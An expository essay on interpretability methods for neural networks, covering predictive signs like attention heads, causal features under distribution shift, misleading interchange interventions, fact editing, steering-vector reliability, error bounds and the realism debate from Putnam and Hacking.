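The researchers guessed that networks with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head followed the rule on most test strings. Only 68 per cent of the networks that favoured nesting had the head, so its absence was much weaker evidence about a network's behaviour than its presence.

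A network's training settings predicted its behaviour better than the head did, except when the combination of settings was new. Li and colleagues scored predictors by AUROC, here the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5. On held-out networks, the head scored 0.85, but depth, width and weight decay alone scored 0.95. When they held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the head scored 0.73 and the training settings scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

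### Removing the pattern

The two main types of hierarchical head are violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to the violating brackets, and sign-matching heads, which do so only if the string ends with a negative balance. In `()))`, a sign-matching head attends to the third and fourth brackets. In `())(`, where the balance ends at zero, it attends to every bracket except the third, which is the only violation.

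Li and colleagues ablated these patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. In networks with violation-detecting heads, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected if the heads helped to carry it out. In networks with sign-matching heads, it strengthened the rule, which showed that those heads had been suppressing the behaviour their presence predicted. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result in a weaker form, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

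This reversal depends on how the heads are sorted. Li and colleagues found it when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but the original forecast used behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. When the team sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The experiment shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but it doesn't show that the heads behind the original forecast usually worked against the rule.

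Ablations on familiar strings would have given little warning of any of this. They reduced accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and their effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the effect on familiar strings accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the effect on new ones. The correlation may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. An engineer who ablates a component on ordinary inputs and sees no change can't conclude that the component will be irrelevant on unusual ones.

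### Turning statements into questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters each, that had learned to turn statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since in training sentences these were the same word. The two auxiliaries are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main clause's gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

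This time the sign was a head in the first three layers that placed more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had one. The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report imply that about 45 of these 59 favoured the grammatical rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The difference is real, but guessing "grammatical" for every network would have been right about two thirds of the time. Ablating the heads changed the networks' preference for the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. As far as ablation could show, then, the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

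Even the description of these heads is open to doubt. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary always comes first, so "attends to the main auxiliary" and "attends to the first auxiliary" fit equally well. The same difficulty arose with "danger" and "crime" in the engineer's sample of questions. Lee, Liu and colleagues would settle such cases by testing each interpretation's predictions on new data (*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, 2026). Li and colleagues could make their forecast without choosing a description, because they needed only a correlation between having the head and following the rule.

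They call their objective instrumentalist and cite Duhem. They treat hierarchical structure as part of their own scientific model of the network, and say it is "sufficient if we can infer it from the traces it leaves". But they also hope to guess which algorithm the network is executing. An instrumentalist can accept that if "algorithm" means only which labels the network gives to which strings. If it means the steps by which the network reaches a label, then naming the algorithm is a claim about the network's internals that the forecasts alone don't support.

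### Causal features under distribution shift

Features that a network uses may still be better guides than ones it doesn't use. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by predicting which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Their five tasks were:

- finding the name that appears only once in a short story;
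- judging whether a price falls within a range;
- naming the country that a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions;
- obeying an instruction to conceal any knowledge of Harry Potter.

They then changed details that shouldn't matter, for example by using Chinese names, a different currency or misspelled instructions. This gave ten shifted settings, in which the model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points.

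Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The name task has the same form as the sentence about Juana, Kristi and the mango, and in the causal account the network records whether the right name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate the activations that carry this record. For a new story, they copy those activations from the model's run on that story into its runs on stories it has already answered correctly. If the activations stand for "first", each of those runs should now produce the first name in its own story. The more reliably this happens, the more likely the model is to answer the new story correctly.

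Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten shifted settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84 per cent higher than earlier methods'. With Chinese names it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the prompt's last token. The probe had scored 0.822 on familiar stories. One exception was the Harry Potter task with longer passages, where the model's confidence scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860.

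A fairer test of causal features is to train the same kind of probe on different activations, because counterfactual simulation differs from a probe in both its method and the activations it uses. Huang and colleagues' scores for these probes, averaged over the ten shifted settings, are 0.78 for activations that carry the causal variable, 0.71 for the last token of the prompt and 0.68 for activations outside the causal variable. If we exclude the exam and Harry Potter tasks, where the causal variable was itself at the last token, the averages over the remaining six settings are 0.81 for the causal variable and 0.70 for the last token.

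However, activations that play a causal role do not always predict behaviour well. Huang and colleagues found early-layer activations that controlled the model's answers almost perfectly when swapped but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports similar limits when the method is applied to computer code. Two open models judged whether their own programs were correct, and the predictors had to forecast which verdicts were right. For Qwen3-Coder, the score of a probe on the causal activations fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 when the programming language changed, while an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. For gpt-oss, the causal methods had no significant advantage. Every predictor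 trained on programming puzzles for Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse than guessing when tested on more practical tasks. The gpt-oss results also show that a variable can control a verdict without carrying any information about whether the verdict is right. In some layers, swaps produced the intended verdict more than 90 per cent of the time, yet a probe on the same activations predicted no better than one on randomly chosen directions.

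Huang and colleagues' results conflict little with those of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues compared many networks to predict which rule each would follow, while Huang and colleagues predicted which answers a single network would get right. Li and colleagues never compared their sign with a causal feature, so they haven't shown that non-causal signs predict better. Huang and colleagues' non-causal features did worse on average but still beat guessing. The two papers do disagree about Huang and colleagues' more general claim that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The question-forming networks are evidence against this claim, unless other components made up for the ablated heads. But the sign's AUROC in those networks was only 0.76, which is not very reliable.

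### A constructed illusion

A causal account can also suggest new inputs to try. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues found that the character count lies on a curve that twists through six dimensions, rather like a helix. A linear probe can still read the count from the activations almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the network stores the count along a straight line. When they replaced the activations typical of one count with those typical of another, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

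Gurnee and colleagues propose that certain heads help to measure the line by attending back to the previous line break. On other text, they found that some of these heads attend to the characters `@@` in git diffs (listings of changes to computer code). They reasoned that `@@` might also draw the heads' attention away from the line break in ordinary prose and so disrupt the count. They inserted it into a passage where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, keeping the length of the line the same. The heads divided their attention between the previous line break and `@@`, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Inserting `@@` also distorted the model's answers when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

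To check whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the model's top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly from code or used as separators. Pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This correlation fits the account, but characters from code might also disrupt the prediction by making the model predict code, where lines break for other reasons.

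Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their description of how the model counts and didn't determine how it combines the widths of several earlier lines. But to predict the illusion, they needed to be right only that the count depends on where these heads attend. Someone who knew only that models with such heads are good at breaking lines would have had no reason to expect `@@` to matter.

### Why a sign can predict without being a cause

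Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change how a painkiller affects them, but their natural hair colour helps predict the effect because the same genes influence both. Training could connect a head with a rule in a similar way. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning to nest, or may be useful on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early in training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers but made these heads more common.

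A probe that predicts an outcome through a common cause can fail when that cause stops varying. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-Coder's activations from before it had written any code. The probe predicted whether the finished program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.891, about the same as a probe on the model's later judgement of the program. Only the problem was available at that point, so the probe was presumably detecting how hard the problem was for the model. That is useful for deciding which problems need checking. But when the probe was used to choose between programs for the same problem, it scored 0.514, close to chance, because the difficulty was the same for both.

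A simple calculation shows how a sign can fail even if no individual network works differently. Suppose that half of all training runs lead a network to represent nesting somewhere. Of these networks, 90 per cent develop the head and 95 per cent follow the nesting rule. Of the other networks, 10 per cent develop the head and 15 per cent follow the rule. Within each group, the head has no connection with the rule. Across all the networks,

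$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{head}) = 0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.15 = 0.87,$$

$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{no head}) = 0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.15 = 0.23.$$

Suppose a new training method leads only 5 per cent of networks to represent nesting, while all the other percentages stay the same. Networks that represent nesting then make up 32 per cent of those with the head, down from 90 per cent, and $P(\text{rule}\mid\text{head})$ falls to 0.41. Something similar may explain why Li and colleagues' sign was less accurate for training settings they had held out.

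The sign can fail completely for a different kind of network. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design with no attention heads of this kind. None of them learned the counting rule, and every one followed the nesting rule on more than 60 per cent of the test strings. Anyone who took the absence of hierarchical heads as evidence of counting would have been wrong about all of them. Someone who uses the sign doesn't need to believe anything about what the heads do, but she still needs a causal belief about training, namely that whatever connected the heads with the rule in the tested networks also applies to the new network.

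Predicting the behaviour of a single unfamiliar model is harder. Li and colleagues could measure how well their sign worked because they could check the behaviour of hundreds of networks. An engineer with one chat model may have thousands of its answers, so she can test a sign that varies from answer to answer, as Huang and colleagues did. But if she wants to know which of two rules the model will follow in a situation that has never occurred, she has no outcome to compare with the sign. She could train and study many small models, but she would then need a reason to think that her large model resembles them. An intervention on the model itself is more useful to her than a correlation from other networks, even though the intervention's effect may change with the inputs.

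A sign is also likely to become unreliable when somebody trains a network to show it. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) makes the general point that anyone who predicts an outcome from its symptoms implicitly assumes that nobody will intervene on those symptoms, whereas a predictor that uses all the direct causes remains valid when somebody intervenes on those causes. If a developer rewarded networks for having hierarchical heads, training could produce the heads without the nesting rule, and the heads would then predict very little.

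Even a feature that affects a model's behaviour can become a poor measure of performance once somebody trains for it. Gurnee and colleagues' interventions suggest that the geometry of a model's character counts affects where it breaks lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on line-breaking itself with one fine-tuned to arrange its character counts in an idealised helix. For lines of 20 to 150 characters, the helix-trained model matched the helix more closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 against 0.73, but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the model trained on the task. Training towards the helix did improve line-breaking, but less than training on the task did.

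## Intervening with an account that may be wrong

The hardware shop would also like the chat model to sound more cheerful. The engineer makes a steering vector from the average difference between cheerful and neutral replies and adds it on every run. She tries this on 200 customer questions, and her colleagues rate the new replies as more cheerful on average. She might now make any of these claims:

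- Local effect: adding the vector makes replies to questions like these more cheerful.
- Transfer: it will do the same elsewhere, for example with complaints, or after the shop rewrites its instructions to the model.
- Identity: the vector stands for cheerfulness inside the model, and adding it does what the model itself does when it writes cheerfully.

Her experiment tested only the local effect. Suppose the vector makes the model use exclamation marks, which her colleagues mistook for cheerfulness. The ratings would still have gone up, but the identity claim would be false, and the effect might vanish if the shop told the model to avoid exclamation marks. Even if the identity claim is true, the effect might not transfer to complaints, because some other part of the model could keep those replies solemn. Ian Hacking's argument that we should believe in things we can manipulate doesn't tell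 her what the vector represents, because it only supports the vector's existence, which nobody doubts.

### A patch that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an interchange intervention can give exactly the result an account predicts without touching the part that normally does the work. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three activations and returns $x$:

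$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

The third activation carries the number to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose a researcher believes that the network stores $x$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. She tests this by running the network on the input 1 and patching in the value along this direction from a run on the input 5.

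1. The activations are $(1,0,1)$ for the input 1 and $(5,0,5)$ for the input 5.
2. Along the halfway direction, the two runs differ only because $h_1$ differs.
3. A patch along this direction has to change $h_1$ and $h_2$ by the same amount. Adding 2 to each closes the gap, which gives $(3,2,1)$.
4. The change in $h_1$ does nothing. The change in $h_2$ adds $2\times2=4$ to the output, which becomes 5.

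The network now behaves as if she had replaced the stored number, and the same thing happens for every pair of inputs. But $h_3$, which carries the number in every normal run, still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing the right name to end a sentence. One of its MLPs sits between the heads that record which name came first and the heads that use this record. Earlier research on the circuit had found that this MLP contributes little. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in it that, when patched, cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent on average, whereas patching the whole MLP raised the preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the cut fell to 13.5 per cent. They also found a direction in the list of activations that every layer adds to. Patching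 this direction cut the preference by 140.7 per cent, and removing its disconnected part only lowered the cut to 127.5 per cent. Either cut was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. They regard this second direction as faithful to the model's computation.

They expect such illusions to be common. The MLP in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions are disconnected from its output, and a misleading patch can use them. They even found an effective direction after giving the MLP random weights. The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues later constructed combine directions in much the same way.

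Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the patches reveal how networks spread information over many activations. They applied the removal test to $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues had called faithful. The removal left the short vector $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and patching along it produced 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ failed the test.

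This result depends on whether we rescale the remaining vector. If we stretch it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' original code did according to the reply, the patch produces 5 and $h_3$ passes. The halfway direction then passes too, because what remains of it points the same way. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues call the labels artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. In GPT-2 the same kind of rotation would mix activations from separate components, and they think the different roles of heads and MLPs are a good reason not to allow it.

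Wu and colleagues also object that the suspicious patch changed only 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components may share a signal, so one that shifts the odds by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The objection is weaker against Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts, where patches did change answers, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. Both sides accept that the patches affect the output, but they disagree about whether an effect produced this way reveals anything about how the network normally works.

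### Activations that never occur naturally

No input can produce the patched state $(3,2,1)$. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce unnatural activations. They examined swaps found by distributed alignment search, reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and the addition of an average difference, such as the engineer's cheerful vector. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. This is hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another can give a point outside the disc, up to $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre.

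An unnatural activation doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues' example shows what can happen when it does. A small network sorts inputs into two classes, which we can think of as positive and negative reviews. It classifies a review as positive if a score is above zero and as negative otherwise. Three units feed the score. Positive reviews activate either the first unit or the second, and negative reviews activate none. When we add the average difference between the classes to the example's two negative reviews, the network classifies both as positive. One gets this label through the first unit, as a real positive review might. The other activates only the third unit, which no natural review activates.

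They then add a third possible answer and a number that represents the context. Once the third unit is active, the model gives the new answer whenever the context number exceeds 0.75, rather than 1.25 as in a normal run. An engineer who tested the intervention only in contexts below 0.75 would see only the label change she wanted.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with a penalty for producing activations that differ from natural ones with the same intended values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty reduced these differences without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, they trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another. Maps whose patched activations strayed further from natural ones during training were less accurate on the new classes, and this distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation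 in accuracy. Measuring it can therefore give an engineer some warning that a map may transfer poorly before she has any examples from the new setting. But a hidden route may still be active even when the patched activations stay close to natural ones.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If an account is right about where a model stores a fact, editing the fact there seems reasonable. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

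Hase and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to locate facts. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model answers "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. To change a fact, Hase and colleagues used ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's designers had used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit.

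Tracing was almost useless for predicting where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the default for ROME, edits were slightly less successful when tracing had found more of the fact there.

Part of the explanation may be that there was little left to predict, because the average success score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer accounted for only 58.5 per cent of the variation in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. This held even for a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to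 give the right answer to a noisy question. The experiments used short English prompts and models that are small by today's standards, so the figures may not apply to current models.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that the best place to change an answer is a separate question from where information travels, not that tracing is wrong about the latter. Makelov and colleagues later proposed a mechanism, based on their finding that a ROME edit in many of the middle layers of GPT-2 XL closely resembles an intervention along a single direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction stops the intervention from working. An edit can therefore create a path to the new answer through an MLP that never stored the old one. That isn't a fault in the edit, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success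 doesn't show that the MLP stored the original fact.

An edit that builds a new route may leave the old information in place elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which editing one fact often failed to change others that logically depend on it. For example, a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend a hotel in Paris to someone who wants to stay near the tower. Joshi and colleagues cite another study in which edited models reverted to their old answers when someone paraphrased the question. A test that repeats the original prompt can't detect either failure.

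### Steering that reverses

Steering vectors can fail even on inputs of the kind that produced them. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested vectors made from average differences in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, using 40 datasets, each aimed at one behaviour. According to the summary in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the effects varied greatly between inputs and, for a significant portion of them, were the opposite of what was intended.

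An average can easily hide such reversals. Suppose the cheerful vector raises the rating by 2 points on 70 per cent of questions and lowers it by 1 point on the rest. The average effect is

$$0.7\times 2-0.3\times 1=1.1,$$

which looks like a success, although nearly a third of customers get a gloomier reply.

Part of the unreliability came from the models' bias towards certain answer words, such as "Yes" over "No", even when the training examples were balanced. The two models were similar in how well each behaviour responded to steering, which suggests that much depends on the dataset. They were less similar in how much the response varied within a dataset, and Tan and colleagues suggest that models may differ in how far they mix irrelevant factors into their representation of a concept.

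Steering also became weaker when new instructions encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and it transferred best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This is awkward for engineers, who usually steer a model because it isn't yet doing what they want.

Engineers can sometimes predict which feature will change a model's output when suppressed by looking at what that feature feeds into. *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, May 2026), Anthropic's notes on work in progress, describes two features that are both active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green and directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

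For each feature, Goel and colleagues listed the passages that activate it most, the words it promotes, and the later features it connects to, giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. The feature that had failed to change the answer connected to features for writing colours as numerical codes. They therefore asked the model for the code for green, and suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The feature's original label was not exactly wrong, but it left out the connection to colour codes, which mattered for choosing an intervention.

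Goel and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the passages, 0.381 when also given the downstream connections, and 0.355 when given the promoted words as well. In a group of four, this moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. The gain is modest and comes from a small set of chosen cases, and Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary.

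Tracing finds where the network carries a fact, while a feature's downstream connections indicate where its influence goes next. This bears more directly on what an intervention will do.

### Stating which interventions a claim covers

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers match each claim to one of Pearl's levels of evidence and say exactly what it covers. Researchers should specify the quantity they are estimating, the class of interventions, and the rival explanations their evidence can't distinguish. For the cheerful vector, the quantity might be the average change in rating. The interventions might add this vector at one layer, at strengths between 0 and 4. The explanations they can't distinguish would include "cheerfulness" and "exclamation marks".

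Joshi and colleagues give an example from BERT of a correlation that supports no claim about control. A simple probe could identify parts of speech with more than 97 per cent accuracy, yet removing the information that such probes use barely affected how well the model predicted words. Joshi and colleagues call a vector that does steer the model a "control handle". To claim that the model represents cheerfulness with that vector, the engineer would also need evidence that the vector works on other kinds of input, affects little else, and combines predictably with other interventions.

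Transfer to a new setting needs a separate argument at every level. Even if the engineer has fully justified a claim about what caused yesterday's reply, she can't infer from it alone how the vector will affect next month's complaints. Joshi and colleagues borrow the idea of transportability from causal inference. An effect carries over to a new setting only if the differences between the settings don't disturb whatever produces it. To check this, the engineer needs some belief about what produces the effect.

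Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found 99 whose wording a reader could take to imply a higher level of evidence than the method provided. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" reduces the number to 87, or 47 per cent. The papers were not a random sample, and a language model did the main classification. Seven models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately. The study measures what the wording might suggest to a reader, and many of the researchers who made the claims may have meant something weaker.

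### Error bounds for interventions

Once a claim specifies a quantity and a class of interventions, it can also have an error bound. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes how to calculate one. The researcher scores every intervention between 0 and 1, for example by giving a 1 whenever the network and the simplified account disagree, as in interchange-intervention accuracy. If she draws $n$ inputs and interventions at random from the population her claim covers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ her average lies within

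$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 1,000 interventions and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.043.

This formula assumes that the researcher chose $n$ in advance. In practice people watch the results and stop when they look good, which makes the margin too narrow. Asiaee's simplest solution is to replace $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, so that the chances of error across all possible stopping points total at most $\delta$. The margin after 1,000 interventions grows to 0.095. A more elaborate method narrows it again when the scores vary little, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in his experiments. The researcher can also test suspected failures more often and reweight the scores so that the average still describes the original population.

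Asiaee's results show that how well a simplified network matches the original can depend heavily on the choice of interventions. He simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped activations between images. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, the same simplified network agreed only 68.9 per cent of the time and no simplification he tried reached 90 per cent, so a certificate is of little use unless it states the swap rate.

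Asiaee also tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small for the name task. Restoring any of them recovered about 96 or 97 per cent of the behaviour, and all five passed a threshold of 95 per cent within 1,545 runs. The certificates therefore don't help us decide which circuit is the mechanism. Asiaee says that his method estimates a chosen quantity and doesn't identify the causal structure. The halfway direction in Makelov and colleagues' small network would get a perfect score however many patches anyone tried.

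### How much of the account has to be right

An account can be wrong about everything inside the network and still be used to produce a local effect. Someone who only wants to patch numbers between ordinary runs of that small network can rely on the halfway direction indefinitely, provided she tests it on a representative sample of the inputs and interventions she will use, with a measure of success that counts reversals as well as the average effect.

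Her account needs to be more accurate if she combines interventions. Suppose a colleague believes that the halfway direction stores the number, concludes that $h_3$ is unused and sets it to 0. A normal run on 1 now returns 0 instead of 1, and the patched run returns 4 instead of 5. The false account was accurate for one class of interventions but fails when somebody uses it to justify another.

To transfer to new conditions, the account has to be right about what the effect depends on. Goel and colleagues could predict that suppressing a feature would change a colour code because they were right about which later features it fed. They didn't need a complete explanation of how the model knows that grass is green. The engineer can expect her vector to keep working under new instructions from the shop only if she is right that those instructions don't interfere with how it works.

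The label may need less precision than the route. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right group of directions for a concept, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. An engineer who doesn't separate the several directions that contribute to cheerfulness may still get cheerful replies, but if she doesn't separate the Eiffel Tower from the Louvre, editing the location of one also changes the location of the other.

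Avoiding side effects requires a more complete account, because an intervention is safe only if nothing important depends on the changed part in some other way. If a developer suppressed the wrong green feature because of its label, the model would still call grass green but would start giving the wrong colour codes. To rule this out from the account alone, he would need a nearly complete list of what the feature influences, including through routes that are inactive in normal runs. No current account of a large language model is that complete, so he has to test for side effects as well.

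Testing for rare side effects takes many runs. If $n$ randomly chosen runs produce no case of a particular side effect, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. To show at that confidence that it happens in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, the engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a case. She also has to know what to look for, and even an unproven account is useful for that. If her vector seems to activate features for agreeing with people as well as features for cheerful words, she should check whether the model now agrees with customers who are wrong about how much weight a shelf will hold.

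## Whether success shows that an account is true

Philosophers have offered two arguments for concluding that an account is true when it keeps making correct predictions and the interventions it suggests keep working. Hilary Putnam argued that a theory's success in prediction is a reason to think it is approximately true, and Ian Hacking argued that the successful use of a thing is a reason to think it exists. Interpretability researchers have recently adapted Putnam's argument to neural networks.

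### Putnam's argument from prediction

Putnam wrote in 1975 that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science a miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* explains the reasoning behind this remark, which is known as the no-miracles argument.

1. The best scientific theories are extraordinarily successful, and often make very accurate predictions.
2. If these theories were far from the truth, their success would be a miracle.
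3. If they are approximately true, their success is what we would expect.
4. We should prefer the explanation that doesn't need a miracle.
5. So the best theories are approximately true, and the unobservable things they describe exist.

Van Fraassen doubts that a theory's truth is needed to explain its success. Scientists discard theories that fail, so we should expect the survivors to be successful, just as we expect living species to be well adapted. But selection explains only why the theories we still have are successful, not what makes a particular theory successful. Similarly, the qualifying rounds of a tennis tournament explain why the finalists are all good, but not what makes any one of them good.

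A more serious objection is that the argument ignores base rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a medical test that never misses a disease but is positive for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about 100 healthy people test positive for every person who is ill, so a positive result means only a 1 per cent chance of illness. Similarly, if true theories are rare enough, most successful theories could be false even if false theories rarely succeed.

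Dawid and Hartmann proposed a repair that uses the overall rate of success in a field. Let $T$ mean that an account is approximately true and $S$ that it succeeds. The laws of probability then give the base rate as

$$P(T)=\frac{P(S)-P(S\mid \text{not } T)}{P(S\mid T)-P(S\mid \text{not } T)}.$$

Suppose that 34 per cent of all accounts of networks pass some test, and that true accounts pass it 90 per cent of the time. If false accounts pass 20 per cent of the time, then 20 per cent of all accounts are true, as are 53 per cent of those that pass. If false accounts pass 30 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent of all accounts are true, and 18 per cent of those that pass. The share of true accounts can therefore be calculated from the pass rates, but the result depends heavily on how often false accounts pass, which is what realists and antirealists disagree about.

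Physicists have no good way to measure how often a wrong account passes a test. Interpretability researchers sometimes do, because they can build networks whose method they know, or use networks with random weights, and count the wrong accounts that pass. Results on random networks suggest that wrong accounts often pass some popular tests. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, finds that the strength of the argument from success to truth depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are. One could therefore accept the argument for chemistry and reject it for a young field that often revises its accounts.

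Antirealists also argue from history, pointing out that scientists have discarded many once-successful theories (*Arguments for and against scientific realism*). Sadi Carnot's theory of the ideal steam engine, for example, was approximately correct about engines, although it described heat as a fluid called caloric, which doesn't exist. Magnus and Callender's *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* explains that neither side has persuaded the other because the argument from history has a base-rate problem too. A list of discarded theories shows little unless we know how many successful theories there have been.

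Many realists respond by believing only the parts of a theory that produced its success. They can keep Carnot's results about engines and give up caloric. Choosing the right parts is much harder before a better theory arrives than after. Someone studying a network is in a better position than Carnot, because she can test each step of her account separately by changing the network and checking whether it responds as that step implies.

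### Hacking's argument from use

Hacking became a realist when a friend described an experiment designed to find free quarks. The experimenters changed the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". He developed the idea in his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening* and in the essay *Experimentation and scientific realism*, which describes electrons as tools for investigating other things.

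1. Physicists regularly use electrons to change other things, such as the charge on a ball.
2. They plan these uses by relying on what electrons do, for example on their negative charge.
3. Only something that exists can change other things.
4. So electrons exist, even if much of the current theory about them is wrong.

This argument, unlike Putnam's, doesn't require any theory to be true as a whole. It resembles Cartwright's argument about the lemon tree, but it starts from what experimenters do with a thing rather than what they use it to explain.

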